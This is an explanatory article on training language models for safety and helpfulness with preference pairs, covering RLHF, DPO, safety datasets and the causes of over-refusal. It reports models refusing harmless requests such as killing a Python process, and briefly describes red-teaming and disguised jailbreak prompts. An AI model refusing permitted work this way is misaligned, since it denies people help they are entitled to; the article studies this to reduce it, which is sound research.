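# Training a language model to be safe and helpful with augmented preference pairs

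## What preference pairs are, and why safety and helpfulness need different ones

A preference pair is one prompt with two responses, one preferred and the other rejected. Developers use such pairs late in the training of a language model, once it can write fluently and follow instructions, to change which answers it tends to give. Much of this work concerns safety. Developers want the model to decline when a user asks for help with a crime but still answer the many users whose requests are harmless. A plain collection of pairs can teach one of these behaviors at the expense of the other, so developers augment it with safety labels, more prompts or more responses.

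Suppose a user asks how to get the most effective poisons, and the model produces three responses. The first is a full answer that names substances and suppliers. The second is a bare, one-sentence refusal. The third also refuses, but it gives a reason and offers something safe instead, such as advice on storing dangerous household chemicals. The full answer helps most with the request, followed by the explained refusal and then the bare one. The full answer is also the most harmful, while the two refusals rank about equally on harm. Anyone who pairs the full answer with the bare refusal therefore has to decide whether the pair should teach helpfulness or safety. *PKU-SAFERLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its dataset with such a pair on poisons, labelling the compliant response "better" and the refusal "safer".

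Judging which of the two refusals is less harmful is close to a toss-up, and only a judgment of helpfulness favours the one with an explanation. A comparison based only on harm also fails when a user asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Refusing does no harm, so the comparison gives the model no reason to answer. This request is a look-alike prompt, a harmless request worded like a harmful one. The model learns to answer it from pairs in which the refusal is the rejected response, and to decline the poison request from pairs in which the refusal is the preferred one.

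### The models and the measures

Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example responses. Developers then freeze a copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference model, and the training method discourages the new model from diverging far from it.

Developers train on preference pairs in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first use the pairs to train a reward model, which scores individual responses, here usually for helpfulness. They then train the language model to write responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

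A cost model scores how harmful a response is, just as a reward model scores how helpful it is, and a cost above zero counts as unsafe. When Ji and colleagues had people grade the safety of responses, the zero point of their cost model fell between grades 3 and 4, where their scale divides unsafe from safe. A judge model is a language model that developers prompt to score or compare responses. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes one such prompt, which requires a yes or no answer and whose criteria include whether a response aids "in a dangerous or illegal act".

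Three rates describe the finished model. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that draw an unsafe response. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. The harmless ratio is the share of the model's responses that a judge finds safe, so on a set of harmful prompts with one response each, it equals 100 per cent minus the attack success rate. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero and a harmless ratio of 100 per cent, so neither figure is very informative without the over-refusal rate.

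### Anthropic's two collections

The practice of gathering the two judgments separately goes back to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two responses at every turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any task they liked and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, which is called red-teaming, and chose the *more harmful* response. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so the labels are noisy. Researchers and workers agreed on only about 63 per cent of a sample.

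The collection ran in three rounds, almost entirely with models of 52 billion parameters.

| Round | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The initial model, before any RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The best of several samples, usually 16, by a reward model's score | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Models already trained with RLHF, renewed about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

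That makes 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness against 44,000 for harmlessness, nearly all of the latter from the weakest model in the project.

To see whether helpfulness and harmlessness data conflict, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures of the two. They held the total at 42,000 comparisons and moved from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of a tenth. Models trained on only one kind of data scored far below chance, about 50 per cent, on the other kind. They had learned a rule that gives wrong answers on the other data, presumably something like "prefer the response that complies". Training on both kinds largely fixed this, and large models performed better on the mixture. When the researchers raised the weight on harmlessness tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 per cent in their smallest model and by 1.5 per cent in their largest.

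The conflict also appeared in the finished assistants. Many early versions gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy to users who expressed even slight displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to too much training on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" probably scores very well on a red-teaming prompt, and a model can learn it easily because it only has to recognise a harmful request.

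Their own instructions to workers had made matters worse. Because workers picked the more harmful response at each turn, the conversations became more harmful, and beyond the first turn the data contained no examples of a good reply to a harmful request. The assistant could learn what to avoid but very little about refusing with an explanation, which the researchers nicknamed "hostage negotiation". Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. They advised others to have workers choose the better response instead.

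Anthropic's follow-up work, *Constitutional AI* (2022), started with assistants trained only on helpfulness comparisons. One aim was to have the assistant explain its objections instead of giving evasive replies. Explaining refusals has since become standard practice in some open models. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) sorts safety prompts by the kind of reply they call for, such as a refusal with a brief explanation, a referral to a helpline, or an answer to only the harmless part of a request.

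### PKU-SafeRLHF: both judgments on the same responses

Each pair in Anthropic's data has a single judgment, so it doesn't show whether the more helpful response is also the less harmful one. A group at Peking University collected both judgments for the same responses, first in a dataset called BeaverTails and then in its successor, PKU-SafeRLHF. With BeaverTails, the group also released a reward model for usefulness and a cost model for harm, and *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) reused both in its experiments.

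PKU-SafeRLHF contains 44,600 prompts, 265,000 responses and 166,800 preferences, according to Ji and colleagues. Every response is labelled safe or unsafe, and about half are unsafe. The annotators also assigned unsafe responses to 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Moderate harm accounts for 72.5 per cent of the unsafe responses, severe harm for 14 per cent and minor harm for the rest. The dataset is large for one devoted to safety. For comparison, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) lists 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, 270,000 in the Tülu 3 mixture and 22,000 in HelpSteer3, all of which are general-purpose preference datasets.

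Most of its text comes from language models. One fine-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote 63.6 per cent of the prompts, and a model without safety training wrote another 14 per cent. The responses come from three smaller Llama-family models the group fine-tuned on general instructions. None was a released chat model, which probably helps explain why so many of the responses are unsafe. A team of 28 annotators worked with an AI system on the labels. The data are in English, and Ji and colleagues warn that specialised fields such as medicine and law carry risks outside the 19 categories.

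The 166,800 preferences are of two types. In the dual type, annotators decide separately which response is more helpful and which is less harmful. In the single type, they weigh everything together and choose one response, which for the poison prompt is the refusal. Ji and colleagues trained three models each way and compared each trained model with its starting point. On harmlessness, the second model won 94.0 per cent of comparisons after training on dual preferences and 88.6 per cent after training on single ones. On helpfulness, it won 87.4 and 84.3 per cent. Dual preferences also gave better results for the other two models, though for the oldest the gap in harmlessness was only 0.4 points. However, the dual runs used a training method with a separate cost model, while the single runs used ordinary RLHF, so some of the gain may come from the method rather than the labels.

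Researchers still train on this data. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (2026) uses 73,907 of its pairs and counts 32,656 (44 per cent) in which both responses are unsafe. The preferred response in each of these pairs is still something a developer would not want the model to say, and the preference alone does not show that.

### What developers add when they augment

Safety labels are the smallest addition to a preference pair because they don't change the pair's text. An ordinary pair has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. The labelled version adds two labels that record whether each response is safe. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, describe SafeDPO as a variant of DPO that takes a standard preference dataset "augmented with binary safety indicators" and uses these indicators to decide how to treat each pair.

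New prompts widen the range of requests the model is trained on. Bai and colleagues showed a large model about ten good user messages at a time and had it write more, which added 369,000 prompts to the 137,000 from their own data. They used these prompts in the reinforcement learning stage, where a prompt needs no ready-made pair because the reward model scores whatever the language model writes. More recently, *Nemotron 3 Super* added synthetic prompts designed to provoke over-refusal, so that training included harmless requests the model was likely to refuse.

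Rewriting changes how an existing prompt is phrased. Ji and colleagues used their 70-billion-parameter model to add background and context to terse prompts, because a dataset of only one-line questions would not look much like real use.

New responses change what a model learns from a prompt, even if the prompt is already in its training data. For harmful prompts, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) pairs a safe response with an unsafe one. For harmless prompts, it uses refusal templates to generate an over-refusal, which becomes the rejected response. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, builds its pairs for harmless prompts the same way. Adding only safety labels to an old dataset can't achieve this, because labels don't create the missing examples in which a good answer is preferred to a needless refusal.

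### From prompt to tested model

The whole procedure runs roughly as follows, although a developer who starts from a published dataset will find some of the steps already done.

1. Gather harmful and harmless prompts, look-alikes among them, and write or rewrite more where the collection is thin.
2. Fine-tune the base model on example responses, and freeze a copy as the reference model.
3. Produce at least two responses to each prompt, from the model itself, from other models or from people.
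4. Have people or a judge model mark the preferred response, and add safety labels if the training method needs them.
5. Train the model on the pairs, either directly with DPO or through a reward model and perhaps a cost model.
6. Measure attack success, over-refusal and the quality of ordinary answers, and compare each with the fine-tuned model from step 2.

Cherednichenko and Klypa fine-tuned base models from eight families on general instructions, trained them on PKU-SafeRLHF with several methods, and tested them on four sets of harmful prompts and two sets of harmless ones. A judge model scored ordinary answers from 1 to 5. DPO and SafeDPO gave very low attack success rates but also raised over-refusal and lowered answer quality, so the tension that Anthropic measured in 2022 is still present in 2026 models. *How I Aligned Your Model* found a similar tradeoff at an earlier stage, where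 the instruction tuning that reduced attack success also increased over-refusal.

### Pairwise training in 2026

Training on pairs is common and well documented for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the video platform Bilibili, describes DPO on more than 100,000 pairs for writing, instruction following and safety. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the sources of its DPO prompts, including the safety prompts. NVIDIA has favoured reinforcement learning but still compares responses in pairs. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compares all the responses to a prompt two by two, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses a reward model that reads two responses together, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares each new response with a fixed one from another open model. By contrast, Cherednichenko and Klypa describe the safety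 methods of the leading proprietary systems as largely undisclosed.

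## How a reward model or DPO learns from a pair

RLHF and DPO share an assumption about how people choose between two responses: the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$. The chance that an annotator prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

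$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73 per cent of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95 per cent.

A reward model is usually the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers fit it by minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one:

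$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is near zero when the preferred response scores far above the rejected one, and it is large when the order is wrong.

The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt wouldn't change the loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, shows that such a shift doesn't change the best language model for those rewards either. Reward scores therefore have no natural zero, though developers often shift them to average zero by convention.

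Suppose two responses to the poison prompt both name poisons, and one is vaguer. A reward model can learn to score the vaguer one 2 points higher without learning that both are unacceptable. A cost model can learn a zero point that separates safe responses from unsafe ones, because its training data also label each response as safe or unsafe.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Once the reward model is ready, RLHF looks for the language model $\pi$ that maximises

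$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The KL divergence is the average, over the new model's responses, of the log of the ratio between each response's probability under the new model and its probability under the reference model. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and discourages it from repeating a few high-scoring answers. Developers usually optimise this objective with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the model to increase the objective.

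DPO starts from the same objective, which has an exact solution. For a single prompt, the objective can be rearranged as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best model. It is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. A reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1, and by about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1.

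The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would require a sum over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. Rafailov and colleagues avoid this by taking logarithms and solving for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt but not on the response. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. Dropping that term and replacing the unknown best model $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, gives each response an implicit reward:

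$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with this reward in it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

The implicit reward of a response is $\beta$ times the log of the factor by which its probability has changed since training began. The expression inside the sigmoid is the margin, the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one.

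### Which pairs get the largest updates

The gradient of the loss gives the direction and size of each update:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \nabla_\theta\, g$$

Here $m$ is the margin, and $g$ is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Each update increases $g$ by pushing the preferred response up and the rejected one down. The sigmoid is a weight between 0 and 1 that gives the largest updates to pairs the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. A pair with a margin of −3 has a weight of 0.95, while a margin of 3 gives a weight of 0.05. Rafailov and colleagues tried a simple version without the weight and found that it could cause the language model to degenerate.

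However, DPO defines "the wrong way round" relative to the reference model. At the start of training, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so every margin is zero and every weight is 0.5. A pair whose unsafe response is thousands of times more likely than the safe one therefore starts with the same weight as a pair the model already gets right. Cherednichenko and Klypa object that DPO also gives pairs of very improbable responses the same weight as pairs of probable ones.

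### A worked example

In this example, a harmful prompt has a safe response, which is preferred, and an unsafe response, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The table gives the log-probability of each response under the reference model and after two hypothetical training runs.

| | Safe response | Unsafe response | Safe minus unsafe | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −40 | −30 | −10 | 0 | 0.693 |
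| Run A | −38 | −45 | 7 | 1.7 | 0.168 |
| Run B | −50 | −57 | 7 | 1.7 | 0.168 |

In run A, the implicit reward is 0.1 × (−38 + 40) = 0.2 for the safe response and 0.1 × (−45 + 30) = −1.5 for the unsafe one, so the margin is 1.7. In run B, the rewards are −1.0 and −2.7, so the margin is also 1.7. The loss is therefore the same in both runs, even though the safe response has become about 7 times more likely in run A and about 22,000 times less likely in run B.

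The example also shows that, partway through training, the loss can fall while the model still favours the unsafe response. The reference model favours that response by 10, so the margin has to pass 1.0 before the safe response becomes more likely. By then the loss has already dropped from 0.693 to 0.313. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, call the region before this point the "undesirable solution space" and argue that training can stall there because the updates shrink. For this pair the weight is still 0.27 when the margin reaches 1.0, so the slowdown is mild. If the reference model favoured the unsafe response by 50, which is quite possible for long responses, the weight at the equivalent point would be below 0.01.

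Yang and colleagues also derive a condition on the reference model. In the example, even the ideal RLHF model favours the safe response only if the true reward gap exceeds 1.0, which means that at least 73 per cent of annotators must prefer that response. They conclude that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives when this condition fails. That seems too strong, since both methods still produce the same model with unlimited data, as derived above. But neither method guarantees that the finished model will rank two responses as people do, and a poor reference model makes a wrong ranking more likely.

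$\beta$ determines how much the gap between the two log-probabilities must grow to reach a given margin. For a margin of 1.7, the gap must grow by 1.7 when $\beta$ is 1, by 17 when it is 0.1 and by 170 when it is 0.01. When Cherednichenko and Klypa varied $\beta$ on a Llama 3.1 model, DPO at 0.01 damaged the text so badly that the attack success rate was no longer a meaningful measure of safety. They cite earlier work that found the best results near 0.1 and worse ones at both extremes. They also found that raising $\beta$ did not reliably keep the model close to its reference. Runs A and B suggest that this is because $\beta$ limits only the growth of the gap between the two log-probabilities, and both can still move far in the same direction.

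### Likelihood displacement

In run B, the loss falls, and so does the average log-probability of the preferred responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is common, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that report DPO pushing the probability of both responses towards zero.

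The preferred response can become less likely even though the gradient pushes it up. The same parameters produce both responses, so when the two are alike, pushing the rejected one down also lowers the preferred one. Probabilities must add up to one, so some other response gains what these two lose. A log-probability of −40 is a chance of about 4 in a billion billion, so the model would hardly ever have written that exact safe response anyway. Which responses gain matters more than the fall itself. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those responses mean much the same as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they mean something much worse.

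*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a three-response example that shows how little a pair constrains the outcome. The reference model gives responses 1 and 2 a probability of one half each and response 3 none. In the only training pair, response 1 is preferred to response 2. A model that gives response 1 a probability of 0.1, response 2 zero and response 3 the remaining 0.9 minimises the DPO loss. RLHF can't produce this model, because its penalty applies to every response the model writes, including those outside the data. Real language models give no response a probability of exactly zero, so the penalty offers weaker protection in practice. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which the lost probability goes instead to the response that the model already gave the highest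 probability. In a model that has had little safety training, that response may well be the harmful one.

Razin and colleagues first produced displacement in a very simple setting. They used DPO to train three models on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-word responses. The probability of the preferred word fell by at least 0.21 in every case. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. They explain this by the way a model represents each word as a vector. The update moves the model along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Much of what the two words have in common cancels, and the remainder can point towards a word with the opposite meaning.

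They then tested refusals. Two chat models each wrote two responses per harmful prompt from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model identified the refusals, which were preferred over other responses, and a reward model broke ties. Because the models already had some safety training, both responses were refusals for more than 70 per cent of prompts. On the training prompts, DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. The drops were similar on held-out prompts. The pairs were meant only to teach refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result.

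To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues developed a similarity score from the model's internal representations. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden vectors the model computes while reading the preferred and rejected responses, the score is

$$\langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score means the two responses are more similar. On general preference data, the score predicted which groups of pairs would have the most displacement, while the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not. Training on only the 5 per cent of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores made refusal rates rise instead of fall. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well, but refusal rates fell when more pairs were kept.

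Displacement doesn't always make a model less safe. Cherednichenko and Klypa's DPO models became safer but refused too much, and when they trained a Gemma 2 model, the likelihood of preferred responses fell sharply. They attribute the excess refusals and poorer answers partly to uncontrolled drift from the reference model. This is plausible, but their comparison doesn't separate drift from the other differences between methods. Several newer objectives try to prevent displacement. For example, the one in *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) does less to lower the probability of rejected responses that are already improbable.

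### Reward-model training and DPO compared

DPO needs the language model, a frozen copy of it and a fixed set of preference pairs. RLHF also needs a reward model and has to generate new responses throughout training. The difference is larger when training for safety, because Safe RLHF, the best-known version with a separate cost model, also has to adjust the weight on safety during training. *BSO* (2026) calls the resulting pipeline "complex and computationally expensive".

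Unlike DPO, RLHF can use prompts without a ready-made pair and responses that the model began to write only halfway through training. *GIFT* (2025) points out that DPO also can't use a judgment of a single response. Safety labels therefore need a modified objective or have to influence the choice of pairs.

Early comparisons favoured DPO. In tests by Rafailov and colleagues, its summaries of forum posts beat human-written references about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO. They used models of up to 6 billion parameters and did not test safety separately. Xu and colleagues tested safety separately on an earlier release of the Peking University data, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They preferred the more helpful response when both were safe and the safer one otherwise. They graded the results with the reward and cost models released with the data, and measured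 helpfulness relative to the Peking University team's own model.

| Training | Responses judged safe | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on general instructions only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after extra fine-tuning on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
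| DPO repeated on the model's own new responses, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |

Most of the gap in safety came from the data. Fine-tuning on safe responses brought the reference model closer to the text in the pairs, and removing pairs whose two responses had the same safety label left only pairs with a clear contrast in safety. But the model had been learning helpfulness from the pairs of two safe responses, so removing them made its answers less helpful. The repeated version of DPO matched PPO's safety, but its answers were much less helpful. It also needed a reward model to label the new responses, which made it less simple than standard DPO.

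More recent results for DPO and reinforcement learning are closer. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO on Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The paper's safety error averages the rate of harmful responses on three benchmarks with the over-refusal rate on a fourth. It fell from 19.57 per cent to 17.92 per cent with DPO and to 15.52 per cent with GRPO. Over-refusal was 2 per cent with both, and DPO scored slightly higher on reasoning.

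If every response in a GRPO group is unsafe and gets the same score, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A model that answers a harmful prompt safely 1 per cent of the time has only an 8 per cent chance of producing a safe response in a group of eight. In preliminary runs, Chen and colleagues found that about half of such groups were entirely unsafe. Training on a ready-made safe response alongside a modified GRPO raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts during training from 24 to 50 per cent, but over-refusal also rose from 10.2 to 14.4 per cent. A preference pair can likewise supply a safe response, even if the model would never have written one.

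The two methods also generalise differently. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained ordinary reward models and DPO's implicit ones on the same pairs with the same loss. In one experiment, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of those responses, the ordinary models were still always right, while the implicit ones were right about 2 per cent of the time. The implicit reward depends on the exact words, so training that raises the reward for one phrasing of an answer can lower it for another. But when both kinds of model were trained on general conversation and tested on mathematics and code, the implicit ones did as well or better.

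*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that in theory, too, either RLHF or DPO can do better, depending on what the reward model and the language model each can't represent. The paper also constructs a case with limited data and a sparse true reward in which RLHF needs far fewer pairs than DPO. DPO is a reasonable place to start for a team with clean, contrasting pairs and a modest budget. The case for a reward model is stronger when harmful prompts are plentiful and good pairs are scarce.

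### What this means for building pairs

Both losses depend on a difference, so the model learns whatever separates the two responses, whether or not the developer meant to teach it. With DPO, if both responses open with the same sentence, that sentence has the same probability in both and cancels from the loss. For example, if the preferred response is a refusal followed by an explanation and the rejected one is the same refusal alone, DPO directly trains the model only on what follows the refusal.

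The obvious way to teach a model to explain its refusals is with pairs in which an explained refusal is preferred over a bare one, but pairs of two refusals lowered refusal rates in experiments by Razin and colleagues. It is probably safer to teach the explanation during supervised fine-tuning, then use preference pairs in which an explained refusal is preferred over a harmful answer. This is less of a problem for a reward model, because training it doesn't change the language model's probabilities.

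Besides contrast within each pair, the data need harmless prompts for which the answer is preferred. If the refusal wins in every pair, the model can fit the data by favoring refusals regardless of the prompt. Length and stock phrases can also become shortcuts. If every preferred refusal opens with the same apology, the apology distinguishes preferred from rejected responses just as well as the refusal itself does, so a model trained with DPO may learn to produce the apology without learning to refuse in other words.

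## Choosing and rewriting the prompts

A model can learn shortcuts from prompts as well as from responses. If every prompt containing the word "kill" comes with a refusal, the model can fit the data by refusing whenever that word appears. To prevent this, a dataset needs harmful and harmless prompts that resemble each other. Four kinds of prompt matter most.

| Kind of prompt | Example | Right reply | Likely result if the data have none |
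|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | How to break into an office filing cabinet and steal documents | Refusal | The model never learns to refuse |
| Ordinary | What happens when a hurricane forms | Answer | Answers get worse, and refusals can spread to any topic |
| Look-alike | How to kill a Python process | Answer | The model refuses because of the wording |
| Disguised harmful | A harmful request reworded to hide its purpose | Refusal | The model refuses the plain version but answers the disguised one |

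*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to train a Llama 3 model on one kind of data at a time. The model started with a harmless ratio of 46.7 per cent and a helpfulness win rate of 50 per cent. Training on ordinary prompts alone raised the win rate to 68.3 per cent but cut the harmless ratio to 30.0 per cent. Training on safety prompts alone raised the harmless ratio to 90.4 per cent but cut the win rate to 35.9 per cent.

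Leaving harmless prompts out of the training data can make a model refuse harmless requests well beyond the topic it was trained on. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, using only harmful prompts paired with refusals. They tested it on the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, which resemble harmful ones and are not limited to politics. The model refused 2 per cent of them before the fine-tuning and 74 per cent after it.

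Disguised prompts need their own examples because ordinary safety training doesn't fully cover them. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) sent harmful prompts, most of them disguised, to four released chat models that had already had safety training. They still collected between 2,153 and 6,410 unsafe answers from each. But if every disguised prompt in a dataset is harmful, the model can learn to refuse prompts just because they are disguised. The WildJailbreak training set, introduced in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), therefore also contains harmless prompts that its developers rewrote with the same techniques as the harmful ones.

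### How refusal spreads to harmless prompts

The labels in this kind of data are usually correct, pairing every harmful prompt with a refusal and every harmless one with an answer. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) points out that existing remedies do little to explain why a model trained on correct labels still refuses harmless requests. Two studies from March 2026 offer compatible explanations.

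The first, by Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, starts from the fact that a model uses the same parameters for every prompt. One training step on a prompt $x$ with response $y$ therefore also changes how likely the model is to give that response to another prompt $x'$. For a small step with learning rate $\eta$, the change is roughly

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x',x)\, G(x,y), \qquad K(x',x) = \nabla_\theta z(x')\, \nabla_\theta z(x)^{\top}$$

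Here $z$ is the list of raw scores the model gives to each possible next token. $G$ describes how the training loss pushes those scores for $x$, and $A$ converts changes in score into changes in log-probability. $K$ measures how similarly the scores for the two prompts depend on the parameters. When $K$ is large, a refusal learned for one prompt carries over to the other, and when it is zero, training on $x$ has no effect on $x'$. Lu and colleagues apply the formula only to the first token of the response, because earlier work found that this token largely determines whether a model refuses.

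They estimated $K$ for 25 harmful prompts, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts while fine-tuning a model on general instructions mixed with refusals. The similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes was high throughout training, and refusals of both rose together. By the end, the two larger models responded safely to more than 90 per cent of harmful prompts but also refused more than 20 per cent of look-alikes. Partway through training, the smallest model assigned a combined probability of about 10 per cent to a list of stock refusals for a question about hurricanes.

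These experiments used SFT, but switching to DPO changes only $G$. The similarity between prompts still determines where the update spreads, so there is little reason to expect DPO to avoid the problem.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of harmful prompts that lead a trained model to refuse harmless prompts too. Harmful prompts usually contain much harmless wording. For example, one of their training prompts is a request for help with forcing open an office's locked filing cabinet to steal the sensitive documents inside. Filing cabinets, documents, offices and requests for an explanation are all harmless, but training connects them with the refusal. Xue and colleagues call such harmless cues refusal triggers.

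To isolate the triggers, they had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful prompt and write a clean version that kept those events. The filing-cabinet prompt became a request to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents "legally and securely". If GPT-4o wouldn't answer the clean version, they repeated the extraction. GPT-4o then rewrote each clean prompt three times, moving further from the original each time. In the filing-cabinet example, the first rewrite only changes the wording, the second drops "legally", and the third drops the filing cabinet and keeps only the general idea of safely obtaining documents from an office.

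The table shows how often a Llama 3 model refused these prompts. Someone had previously modified this model to refuse very little.

| Harmless test prompts | Before training | After training on harmful prompts only | After training with harmless prompts included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean versions | 3.63% | 100.00% | 71.37% |
| First rewrite | 3.23% | 100.00% | 70.56% |
| Second rewrite | 3.21% | 99.60% | 64.26% |
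| Third rewrite | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

The column for training on harmful prompts only is weak evidence about triggers, because a model that refuses nearly everything will refuse these prompts too. The last column, where the harmless examples had a weight of 0.8 in the loss, is better evidence. Refusals there fell as the prompts became less similar to the training data, but the model still refused 45 per cent of the loosest rewrites, so refusal spreads beyond close matches in wording. In a separate test on a Llama 2 model, Xue and colleagues found that the harmless prompts it refused were closer to the triggers in its internal representations than the ones it answered.

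Changing a single word can also affect whether released models refuse a harmless prompt. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless prompts that eight models refused and replaced one word in each with a harmless synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that they expected to have no effect changed refusals by at most 2 points. They also added a single alarming word to harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. This produced a refusal rate 37 points higher than adding a neutral word did.

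*Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026) attributes such effects to verbs like "attack" and "destroy", which mostly appear alongside refusals in training data. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, also found that stock refusal sentences in responses strengthen the link. But the wording Xue and colleagues identified is often bland, so a developer can't find all the triggers by searching for violent words.

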